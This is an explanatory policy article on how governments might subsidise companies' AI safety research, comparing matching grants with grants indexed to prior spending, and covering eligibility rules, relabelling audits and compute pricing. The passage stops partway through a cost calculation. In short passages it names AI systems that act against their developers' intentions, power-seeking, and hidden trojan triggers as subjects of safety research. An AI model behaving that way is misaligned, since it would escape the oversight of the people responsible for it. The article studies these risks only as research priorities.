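# Public subsidies for private AI safety research: matching grants and grants indexed to prior spending

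## Why governments might pay companies for safety research, and the two ways of paying

A subsidy for private AI safety research is public money that lowers a company's cost of studying how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems safer. Governments have long subsidised business research and development (R&D) through grants and tax relief, and they could use the same tools for AI safety. The government can pay in proportion to what the company itself spends (a matching grant) or according to how the company's spending compares with its past spending (a baseline-indexed grant). Most of the evidence on such schemes comes from R&D in general and applies to AI companies only by analogy.

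### What safety research is

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes technical safety research as work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". It covers measuring how dangerous a system is, building safer systems, controlling them in use, and preparing society for failures.

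A dangerous-capability evaluation, for instance, tests whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to translate the numbers inside a model into concepts people can understand. Control researchers look for ways to monitor a system and stop it even if it acts against its developer's intentions.

The line between safety research and ordinary product work is blurred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that it also made chatbots more helpful. Companies have their own reasons to pay for such work.

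### Why firms may do too little of it

Safety findings are mostly ideas, such as tests, algorithms and training recipes. Once a company publishes one, rivals can use it for free, and economists call the benefit to those rivals a spillover. Suppose a developer could run a $10 million project that would save it $6 million and save each of four rivals $4 million. The industry would gain $22 million for an outlay of $10 million, but the developer would lose $4 million, so it declines. *R&D tax incentives*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the same reason for subsidising business research of every kind, pointing to benefits beyond those that the firms can capture.

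Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies the argument to AI. Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, and the paper is mainly a case for compulsory insurance, but one section argues that firms have weak incentives to fund exploratory research. Such research has a high fixed cost that the firm must pay before it knows whether anything will come of it, and other firms can use the results. Trout's worry is about new approaches, such as systems with mathematically provable safety guarantees, since firms already refine established methods at their own expense. Because control research, capability evaluation and interpretability are all young fields, Trout infers that much exploratory work remains, strongly suspects that too little is being done, and concludes that public grants "remain essential". Trout bases this conclusion on the features of the research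 and does not measure a shortfall.

Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into research areas, then asked whether reputation, regulation or usefulness gave the companies a reason to pursue each area. Three areas had few or no papers and weak prospects of attracting more: multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting), safety by design, and "model organisms" (small models built to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour). The count is now more than two years old and leaves out the companies' unpublished research.

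Firms lose little by sharing some kinds of safety work. Casper and colleagues compare this to Boeing and Airbus exchanging information on aviation safety. But a firm that is happy to share a finding may still prefer that a rival pay for the research.

The other reason for underspending is that an accident can hurt people who never dealt with the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that lets people make intimate images of someone without consent, where the harm to the victim never appears in the developer's accounts. Companies have even less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A developer that holds back a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful competitor.

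Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models this problem formally. AI agents divert some computing capacity from the work their owners want, and total diversion raises the probability of a loss that hits every firm. Each investor considers its own exposure to that loss but treats the probability as fixed, because one firm's capacity barely changes it. Pinter then lets owners pay for verification that curbs diversion. If every firm verifies more but keeps its AI capacity unchanged, welfare need not rise, because wages go up, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and part of the diversion returns. A small coordinated shift of money from capacity to verification can raise welfare. If the model is a fair guide, safety spending may achieve less when it is added to full expansion than when the same amount replaces some of that expansion.

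### How much spending the risk could justify

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from a number that United States agencies already use when they set safety rules: about $10 million for the value of a life. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per head. Jones then asks how much of the risk money could actually remove, and writes the risk that remains after spending x as

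δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α is how well the money works. Society should spend until the last dollar of consumption it gives up is worth just as much as the risk that dollar removes.

In the main case, a one-time 1% risk of extinction arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The welfare of future generations has no weight. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%.

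The more modest claim, that at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases, rests largely on 10 million simulations. Jones drew the risk from a range of 0 to 2%, the share of that risk that could be removed from 0 to 100%, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. He also varied the effectiveness of spending and the length of the period. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. One percent of United States GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026).

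The runs that end at zero show where the argument is weakest. Spending nothing is best when

ξ × T × W < 1

ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is the value, in years of GDP, of the lives at stake in the removable risk. The main case gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the product falls to 0.6 and the right amount to spend is zero. So a sceptic could accept the value of life and the 1% risk and still reject the spending by doubting that it would work. Jones chose the ranges for φ and ξ without measurements, and the 65% depends on those choices.

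The figure also covers every kind of mitigation, by anyone, so it doesn't show how much research companies should do or what share of the cost the public should pay. But Jones sees "huge externalities" in what AI developers do, and asks whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, should fund safety research.

### The case against paying

Companies already profit from safe products. Trout acknowledges that a firm that stopped its chatbot inventing facts would win customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, which bear the cost of any accident. In this model, competition generally pushes those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The provider may still invest too little, because it bargains over its fees and receives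 only part of what its safety work is worth to its customers.

Tsoy's model also implies that a modest subsidy to the provider would not make the final product safer if customers already pay for extra safety training of their own, because they would cut that training by as much as the provider adds. Subsidising the customers would make the product safer. However, the model covers only everyday errors, not catastrophes. Trout argues that competition does little to reward companies for preventing disasters so rare that no customer can see the difference. The objection therefore applies much more to subsidies for product reliability than to subsidies for work on catastrophic risk.

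Leading developers are also rich, but being able to pay for safety research doesn't mean they gain by paying for it. Around the time it filed for a stock-market listing in 2026, Anthropic expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and its first quarterly operating profit, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. A rich developer still has the same reason as a poor one to turn down the $10 million project that returns it $6 million. However, wealth affects the chance that a company would have funded a given project anyway, in which case the public money buys no additional research.

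Liability or mandates might lead companies to invest in safety without public money. In Tsoy's model, higher fines and sufficiently demanding safety minimums both raise this investment but lower profits, and an overly strict minimum can drive the provider out of the market. The model assumes perfect enforcement, but courts may struggle to trace a harm to a design choice when developers, application builders and users all contributed to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves this difficulty unresolved. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of damages is a weaker deterrent for the largest disasters. Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks, ideally through one specialised insurer that also funds shared safety research, but does not expect insurers to fund speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to their clients' existing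 products.

Liability also doesn't prevent spillovers, since rivals can use a developer's findings for free even if the developer pays for every harm it causes. The case for public funding is therefore strongest for exploratory research on rare and severe risks, provided that others can use the results. However, Delaney and colleagues list several reasons for companies to keep safety results private, including that the results can make a competitor's models more capable.

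### Matching grants and baseline-indexed grants

A *matching grant* gives a company public money in fixed proportion to what it spends of its own money on eligible research. If a company spends $10 million on interpretability and the match is one-to-one, the government adds $10 million, for a total budget of $20 million. The *subsidy share* is the part of each eligible dollar that the government pays, here 50%. A match of m public dollars for each company dollar gives a share of m/(1 + m), so one public dollar for every three company dollars is a share of 25%.

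The other design is the *baseline-indexed grant*, whose size or eligibility depends on a *baseline*, the level of past spending against which the government compares the firm's current spending. The phrase "indexed to prior spending" covers three different rules, which can be illustrated with a developer whose baseline is $20 million and who spends $25 million this year.

- An *incremental grant* pays a share only of spending above the baseline. At a share of 50%, the extra $5 million earns $2.5 million.
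- A *maintenance-of-effort condition* lets the firm have a grant only if its spending stays at or above the baseline. The developer passes and collects a fixed grant of, say, $2.5 million.
- A *grant proportional to past spending* pays a percentage of the baseline, whatever the firm does now. At 12.5%, the developer again receives $2.5 million.

The payments coincide only because the developer happens to spend $25 million.

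| Spending this year | Incremental grant | Fixed grant with maintenance of effort | Grant proportional to past spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | $0 | $0 | $2.5 million |
| $20 million | $0 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $25 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $30 million | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

The incremental grant rewards a firm for increasing its spending, maintenance of effort for not cutting it, and the proportional grant for having spent in the past. Economists compare such rules by their *marginal incentive*, which is what the subsidy adds to the firm's return on its next dollar of research, counting effects on later grants. For the developer at $25 million, the incremental grant adds 50 cents this year and the other two add nothing. If this year's spending feeds into next year's baseline, an extra dollar now also shrinks a future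 incremental grant, raises the amount the firm must spend to meet maintenance of effort, and enlarges a future proportional grant.

The effect of a subsidy depends on *counterfactual spending*, the amount the firm would have spent without it. Suppose a firm would have spent $20 million on safety research, and that under a one-to-one match total research comes to $26 million, with the firm and the government each paying $13 million. The *additionality*, or research that happens only because of the subsidy, is $6 million. The *windfall*, or public money for research the firm would have done anyway, is half of the original $20 million, or $10 million. The $7 million drop in the firm's own spending, from $20 million to $13 million, is *crowding out*, and the firm may use that money for anything, including faster AI development. Firms may also engage in *relabelling*, which means reporting other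 work as eligible research to collect the subsidy. If $2 million of the reported $26 million is relabelled product testing, true additionality is only $4 million.

Nobody outside a firm can observe what it would have spent without a grant, and a baseline of past spending is a poor estimate of that amount in a fast-growing industry. A developer that already planned to raise its safety budget from $20 million to $30 million would collect $5 million from a 50% incremental grant without changing its plans.

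### When the subsidy is a tax credit

With a grant, an agency funds research directly and can choose the projects. A tax credit cuts a firm's tax bill by a percentage of its eligible spending, and the firm chooses the projects. The OECD considers tax relief relatively easy to administer but hard to aim at a particular priority. It has found that tax incentives and direct funding raise general business R&D investment about equally on average. Tax incentives work particularly well for experimental development, while direct funding does comparatively better for basic and applied research. The OECD's analyses did not examine AI safety, but if the same pattern held there, grants would be better suited to the exploratory work that firms are most likely to neglect.

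A tax credit can follow either design. A flat 25% credit on every eligible dollar works as a match with a subsidy share of 25%. The United States federal research credit works as an incremental grant, because section 41 of the tax code, which PolicyRisk reproduces, sets it at 20% of qualified research expenses above a base amount. Its incentive effect is weaker than the 20% rate suggests, and equals that of a flat credit of around 8.2%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit*.

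A firm that owes no tax has nothing to deduct a tax credit from, which matters for AI start-ups that run at a loss. According to the OECD, 33 of its 38 member countries gave tax relief on R&D spending in 2025, but they treat loss-making firms differently. Austria and Norway pay refunds, so a loss-making firm gets as much as a profitable one. Spain and Portugal let the firm carry the credit forward to later years, which makes it worth less. At the 10% interest rate in the OECD's modelling, a $10 million credit that a firm can use only after five years is worth about $6.2 million today. In Japan, a loss-making firm gets no benefit. The United States lets some firms with gross receipts under $5 million use up to $500,000 of the credit against payroll taxes. A small safety start-up might qualify, but a leading developer with billions in sales would not, however large its losses.

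## Deciding which work and which costs count as safety research

Matching grants and baseline-indexed grants are both based on the spending a firm reports, so the government has to define eligible spending before it can calculate any payment. A loose definition makes a matching grant more expensive. Under a baseline-indexed grant, a firm could also show growth by counting more of its staff as safety researchers than it did the year before.

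### Four ways to draw the line

The simplest rule is for the government to publish a list of research areas and count any spending that fits one of them. The 11 areas that Delaney and colleagues used to sort company papers could serve as such a list. Firms can predict what a list will cover, and officials can apply it quickly. But the areas overlap (the reviewers had to pick a single best fit for some papers), and their boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. For example, the reviewers left out methods for making models harder to steal, which they classed as technical AI governance. A list also goes out of date. One compiled in mid-2024 from the companies' own papers would have had no heading for control research, because the review found no company papers on it.

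Under a purpose test, the firm has to show that it does the work mainly to reduce risk, using project plans and budget requests from before the work began. The test adapts to new topics, but it relies on evidence the firm writes itself. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) asserts, without measuring either pattern, that work by a well-known safety team tends to be labelled safety research by default and that researchers may present capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. The test is even weaker when a company's mission is broad. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its stock-market listing, gives the company's public benefit purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", which could describe nearly everything it does.

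The agency could instead use a benefit test, which counts spending if most of the benefit goes to people other than the firm and its customers. This test follows the economic case for a subsidy most closely, but officials would have to forecast the value of research that nobody has done yet. They could use publication as a proxy for spillovers, but that works badly for some defences, because published robustness research can show attackers how to get round those defences.

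The last option is for a panel to approve each project before the firm spends anything on it. The panel can weigh purpose and benefit together and reject the routine parts of a proposal. But its members need to understand frontier research, so many qualified people will work for an applicant or have recently left one. Approval also takes time, and the field changes within months.

The rules give different answers on borderline work.

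| Borderline work | List of areas | Purpose test | Benefit test | Advance approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training models from human feedback | Counts if listed | Unclear, since the aims are mixed | Mostly fails | Can pick out the speculative part |
| Jailbreak defences | Count under robustness | Usually count | Depends on the harm | Can favour defences against severe misuse |
| Interpretability | Counts | Usually counts | Counts if others can use the results | Can require publication |
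| Security of model weights | Depends on the list | Unclear | Split between firm and public | Can fund new methods and refuse routine security |
| Evaluations that the law requires | Count | Unclear, since the firm must comply anyway | May count | Can fund only what goes beyond the law |

Human feedback is hard to classify because the term covers very different work, from the established technique that makes chatbots helpful to debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments and a human judges between them. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to concentrate on techniques that pay off quickly, so a subsidy for all human feedback research would mostly fund product development.

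A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. An offensive joke embarrasses the developer, but if the model helps with a biological weapon, the harm falls on strangers. The same defence may stop both, in which case no accounting rule can correctly divide its cost between protecting the developer's reputation and protecting the public.

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A developer has strong reason to protect them because they are valuable, but a thief who removed the model's safeguards could also endanger people with no connection to the company. Guards and access controls are not research, though a new way of detecting theft might be.

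Evaluations that the law requires can be excellent safety work but a poor use of a subsidy, because firms have to pay for them with or without a grant. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires safety evaluations of general-purpose AI. Developing a better test than the law requires is a stronger candidate for subsidy, though Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may design tests that their own models can pass easily.

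A sensible scheme would probably use a list to exclude plainly unrelated work, apply a benefit test within each listed category, and require advance approval only for the largest projects. Few companies train frontier models, so a panel could review all the large projects.

### Why benchmark scores cannot settle the question

An agency might try to avoid these judgements by paying for work that raises a model's score on a safety benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. Ren and colleagues examined how far such scores simply reflect a model's general ability.

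They scored 26 chat models on 12 ability tests, including mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They combined each model's results into one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of tests on which the models differ most. That score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are exactly reversed.

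| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
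| Calibration error | Has confidence that matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
| GCG | Resists an automated jailbreak | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. They conclude that around half of safety benchmarks largely track general capability and computing power. A developer could raise its ETHICS or TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model, and a subsidy tied to that score would help pay for that model.

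Where the correlation is negative, the more capable models did worse. This is almost guaranteed for the weapons benchmark, which penalises knowledge, so the sycophancy result is more informative. If ordinary progress makes a problem worse, developers cannot wait for a better model to solve it, and research on it is a better candidate for public money.

These correlations are measured across models, but a subsidy pays for individual projects. The Brier score, which mixes accuracy with calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, but researchers can still use it to compare two calibration methods on the same model. An agency could therefore ask for results on one fixed model before and after the research. Ren and colleagues doubt that such conventions last once a benchmark becomes popular. They note that early researchers on image corruption controlled for general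 ability, but later ones drifted away from doing so.

A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures anything worthwhile, either. The study also left out areas without well-established benchmarks, including transparency and trojans (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off), and exploratory work often has no benchmark yet. The models, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date. But it is still difficult to tell safety work from capability work. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues for a tax credit for safety research and still calls this difficulty the most serious objection to the credit.

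### Areas that firms already fund for their own reasons

Work can be safety research and still need no subsidy. Of the 80 company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted, 69 were in four areas that companies have commercial reasons to work on: human feedback (31), interpretability (19), robustness (10) and safety evaluations (9). Human feedback makes products more helpful and less likely to offend. Robust systems can be used for higher-stakes tasks such as surgery or driving. Evaluations help satisfy regulators. Interpretability research impresses engineers whom companies want to hire, and understanding models better may make it easier to build more useful ones.

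Only three papers studied power-seeking, the tendency of an AI system to gather money or influence as a means to its goals. Companies may have a commercial incentive to avoid this research, because some methods of limiting power-seeking could also make autonomous systems less useful to customers.

Paper counts are at best a rough guide to windfall, because one paper may need three people and another millions of dollars of compute (the chip time used to train and run models), and because companies may keep robustness work private. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history might explain this better than general commercial incentives. If a rule excluded interpretability because companies already fund it, that reason might therefore hold only for Anthropic.

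### What developers disclose about safety spending

There appear to be no public figures that allow a comparison of the leading developers' safety spending in 2025 or 2026. Listed companies have to report their total R&D expense, but accounting rules do not require them to report safety spending separately.

Anthropic's filing of October 2026 gives some idea of how widely estimates of a company's safety spending could vary. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company's compute bill for the first half of the year was almost $9 billion. The outlet estimates that at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic treats its compute as one pool for all its work and has not published how it divides it. The published totals are consistent with safety research taking 1% of the $5.9 billion, or $59 million in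 six months, but also with it taking 20%, or about $1.2 billion.

Companies also have reasons to describe the same work differently to different readers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, presumably because investors would rather not hear about them. A subsidy would give companies a reason to emphasize those costs instead. An agency could limit this by requiring companies to publish their safety spending under the same definition they use to claim the subsidy.

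The best-known public commitment on safety resources broke down partly over definitions. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who all said the team never received anything close to this. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned.

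One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, reported that the team's actual share was around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That percentage may not be directly comparable with the promise, which covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had since tripled, keeping the promise in full would have required less than 7% of the new total.

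A grant agreement would need to specify in advance the date of the total, the period, the unit and the type of chip. The type of chip matters because an hour on an old chip supports less research than an hour on a new one.

### Pricing pay, contracts and compute

Pay is the easiest cost to check because companies already keep payroll records for other purposes. It is harder to decide how much of that pay counts as safety spending, since researchers divide their time between projects and some engineers maintain computing clusters that everyone uses. If eligible pay includes stock awards at their current price, a safety team at a company whose value is rising fast can double in cost in a year without doing any more work. Valuing the shares on the day the company grants them avoids this particular problem.

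An agency can check spending on outside contracts against the invoice and the supplier's own record of the sale, but the price is trustworthy only if the parties are independent. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists large computing contracts with companies including Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, and notes that some of the suppliers are or will be Anthropic shareholders. An agency that pays a share of such bills should compare the prices with those unrelated customers pay.

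A firm gets no invoice for each project that uses its own chips, so the agency has to choose a price. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, lasts five years and is in use 80% of the time. That comes to about 86 cents per hour of use, and electricity, buildings and staff might bring it to $1.20. If the same chip rents for $2.50 an hour on the open market, a project that uses a million chip-hours comes to $1.2 million at the firm's own cost and $2.5 million at the market price. A 50% subsidy based on the market price would pay the firm $1.25 million, enough to cover the whole project and leave a $50,000 profit.

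The argument for a higher price is that chips are scarce. Anthropic has said that customer demand consistently exceeds its available compute, and Tom's Hardware puts its revenue at $2.08 per dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026. A developer in that position may lose more by lending chips to safety researchers than the chips cost to run, so a subsidy of half the running cost may not persuade it to lend them. But paying for lost sales would compensate a company for profits it chose not to make. It is cleaner to pay on audited cost and raise the subsidy share if the incentive proves too weak, because legislators can see what they are paying.

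The agency also has to decide whether a company can claim the cost of training the model under study. Safety research often requires a frontier model that is expensive to train, but the company would have trained it anyway. The claim should therefore cover only the extra computing for the safety experiments.

### When AI agents do much of the research

These rules assume that people do most of the work, which is becoming less true. Mint reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz quotes a critic of the company who complains that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. These figures are not specific to safety research, but there is little reason to expect safety teams to work very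 differently.

As AI agents take over safety research, the main cost shifts from salaries to compute. A scheme that counted only salaries would miss most of the effort, and one that counted researchers would make a firm that automated its safety research look as if it were neglecting it. The agency should price a firm's own agents at the cost of running them, because a developer could otherwise try to charge its safety team the retail price of its own model. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, which would put its average retail price at between six and seven times that cost. At a subsidy share of 50%, a claim at retail prices would then return more than $3 for every dollar the firm spent on computing.

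Automation also weakens the link between spending and research. If AI agents can do for $2 million what took $10 million of staff time last year, a firm could cut its spending by 80% without cutting its research. It would then fail a maintenance-of-effort condition set in dollars. Keeping its spending at $10 million would mean doing about five times as much research, which the government might welcome but may not have intended to require.

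AI agents may make subsidy claims easier to check, because each run can leave a log of its instructions, computing time and output, whereas a person's timesheet records only hours. But an agent can also write a convincing safety rationale for any project in seconds, which makes a purpose test that relies on documents less reliable.

### How much firms relabelled under a Chinese tax cut

The best measurement of relabelling here comes from a general R&D programme, so it is at most indirect evidence about AI companies. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies InnoCom, a scheme that cuts a firm's income tax if its R&D spending reaches a set percentage of its sales. From 2008 the thresholds were 6% for small firms, 4% for medium firms and 3% for large ones. Qualifying firms paid 15% of their profits in tax instead of 25%. Like a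 maintenance-of-effort condition, this is an all-or-nothing test, but it compares R&D spending with the firm's sales rather than with its past spending.

Using tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year, Chen and colleagues plotted how many firms reported each level of R&D. Far more firms were at or just above the thresholds than a smooth curve would predict, which economists call bunching. Small firms bunched only at 6%, medium firms only at 4% and large firms only at 3%. Large foreign-owned companies already had low tax rates before the 2008 reform, and showed no clear bunching. After the reform ended that advantage, they began to bunch at 3%. This pattern is hard to explain by anything except the tax cut.

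They compared the actual distribution with a smooth estimate of what it would otherwise have been, and found that the scheme raised reported R&D in 2011 by about 25% among large firms in the affected range, 17% among medium firms and 10% among small ones. Some of the increase was real. To find out how much was relabeled spending, they used the fact that Chinese firms record R&D as a type of administrative expense, alongside office salaries and travel. If a firm relabels office costs as R&D, its other administrative expenses should fall by the same amount.

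They fell abruptly at each threshold. Among large firms the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues then fitted these patterns with a model in which firms choose between doing more research and relabelling. The model implies that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported R&D on average, even though firms had to undergo a special audit to enter the scheme. This estimate depends on interpreting the drop as relabelling. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some firms may really have moved money from administration into research, or begun to count R&D they had previously overlooked.

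The percentage shouldn't be applied to AI developers. Safety and capability research use the same people, chips and methods, so relabelling capability research as safety research is probably easier than relabelling office travel as R&D. But an AI safety agency would have far fewer firms to monitor than the Chinese authorities, who had to watch a very large number of manufacturers.

### Whether relabelling would pay, and how to audit for it

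Arbel argues that companies would have little reason to relabel capability research as safety research, because they already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities. Arbel thinks it would be irrational for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially at the risk of a scandal, but also proposes attestation and audits.

A larger subsidy gives firms more reason to relabel other costs as R&D. A hypothetical Chinese firm with sales of 1,000 million yuan, profits of 100 million and real R&D of 22 million would need 30 million of R&D to reach the 3% threshold. Relabelling 8 million of office costs would save it 10 million in tax, more than the amount relabelled. A flat 20% credit on the same 8 million would be worth only 1.6 million. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, larger tax cuts also drew in firms with stronger motives to relabel.

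But a company can relabel work without moving any money, simply by reporting some of the capability work it was going to do anyway as safety research. If a developer relabelled 5% of a $5.9 billion research bill, a 20% credit would pay it about $59 million. That is small compared with a leading developer's revenue, but companies pay tax advisers to find much smaller savings. Arbel's argument is persuasive for a small capped grant, but much less so for an uncapped credit on everything a developer calls safety.

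The fine needed to deter firms from relabelling other work as safety research depends on how often auditors catch them. Suppose relabelling brings in $4 million, and a firm that is caught repays the money and pays a fine. If auditors catch one case in five, the fine has to exceed $16 million before relabelling loses money on average. If they catch half, it only has to exceed $4 million. Better audits can therefore replace much harsher penalties, which courts might be reluctant to impose.

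Auditors could borrow the Chinese method and require developers to report all their research spending by category. They would look more closely if safety spending rose while spending in a neighbouring category fell by the same amount, though the company may have truly changed its priorities. Financial auditors can confirm that the chips ran and the staff were paid. To find out what the work was for, the agency would need technical reviewers who can read the code, job logs and results under a duty of confidentiality.

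Relabelling is also easier to police when there are few claimants. Chen and colleagues find that a flat tax credit is more effective than a threshold when firms can't easily relabel other spending as R&D. When they can, a threshold may do better, because officials can watch a smaller group of firms more closely. An AI safety agency could audit every large claim each year without a threshold, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

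Fines are of little use when competent people disagree about whether a project is safety research. A team that improves a model's ability to check its own reasoning may sincerely consider this safety research, while an auditor considers it product development. For such projects, the firm should be able to get a binding ruling before it spends the money.

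## Calculating what each design costs and what it rewards

Once an agency has decided which costs count, it can estimate what a subsidy will cost and how much research it will buy. For this it needs the subsidy share, the amount the firm would have spent without the subsidy, and a rough estimate of how much more research the firm does when research becomes cheaper.

### A developer that would spend $100 million anyway

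Suppose a developer would spend S₀ = $100 million a year on safety research without any subsidy. If the government pays a share s of each dollar, the developer's price for a dollar of research falls from $1 to 1 − s. Economists describe the response with an *elasticity*, e, which is roughly the percentage by which spending rises when the price falls by 1%. Total spending, including the public money, becomes

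S₁ = S₀(1 − s)^(−e)

With a share of 25% and an elasticity of 1, the developer raises its research to 100/0.75 = $133.3 million.

An elasticity of 1 fits a developer that gets steadily less out of each further dollar of research. If S million dollars of research is worth 100 ln S million dollars to the developer, one more dollar of research is worth 100/S dollars. The developer keeps spending until the next dollar of research is worth only what the developer pays for it. Without a subsidy, it stops at $100 million, where 100/S = 1. If it pays 75 cents on the dollar, it stops at $133.3 million, where 100/S = 0.75.

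An uncapped match pays the share on all of this spending:

cost of match = s × S₁

The government pays a quarter of $133.3 million, or $33.3 million, and research rises by the same amount, so each public dollar buys one extra dollar of research. The developer's own spending stays at $100 million, so there is no crowding out. If the elasticity were below 1, the developer would replace some of its own spending with public money.

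An incremental grant with a baseline B pays only on spending above it:

cost of incremental grant = s × (S₁ − B)

With a baseline of $100 million, the developer still pays 75 cents of each dollar it spends above the baseline, so it again chooses to spend $133.3 million. The government pays a quarter of the extra $33.3 million, or $8.3 million, so each public dollar buys four dollars of additional research. This grant costs $25 million less than the match. The difference, s × B, is the match's windfall, a quarter of the $100 million the developer would have spent anyway.

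In *Tax Incentives for Research & Development*, Rao and Simcoe explain that the United States research credit is incremental because, in principle, this design has the same incentive effect as a credit on all spending and costs the treasury less. They add that the base is hard to define in practice.

The four-to-one figure is 1/s, and it holds for any elasticity above zero if the baseline is exactly right. It slightly overstates the incremental grant's advantage because it compares a small programme with a large one. A government with the match's full $33.3 million to spend could offer an incremental grant at a share of about 43%. The developer would then spend about $176.8 million, of which $76.8 million would be extra research, 2.3 times what the match buys for the same money.

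### When the baseline is wrong

Suppose the developer was already planning to expand to $150 million, while the baseline stays at $100 million. The subsidy raises its spending to $200 million, so the incremental grant costs $25 million and produces $50 million of extra research. Half of the grant is windfall because it pays for growth the developer had already planned. A match would cost $50 million for the same result, so even an outdated baseline saves money. But the saving is fixed at s × B, so it becomes a smaller share of the match's cost as the firm outgrows its baseline.

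| Spending without a subsidy | Extra research under a match | Cost of match | Extra research under an incremental grant | Cost of incremental grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $26.7 million | $26.7 million | $0 | $0 |
| $100 million | $33.3 million | $33.3 million | $33.3 million | $8.3 million |
| $150 million | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| $1 billion | $333.3 million | $333.3 million | $333.3 million | $308.3 million |

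*All rows use a share of 25%, an elasticity of 1 and a baseline of $100 million.*

The first row shows the opposite error. A developer that would spend only $80 million without the grant has to add $20 million of unsubsidised research before it receives any incremental grant, so it does better by ignoring the scheme.

The benefit function gives the exact point at which a firm walks away. Moving from $100 million to $133.3 million costs the developer $33.3 million and brings benefits worth 100 ln(133.3/100) = $28.8 million, a loss of about $4.6 million before the grant. The developer takes part only if the grant covers that loss:

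0.25 × (133.3 − B) ≥ 4.6

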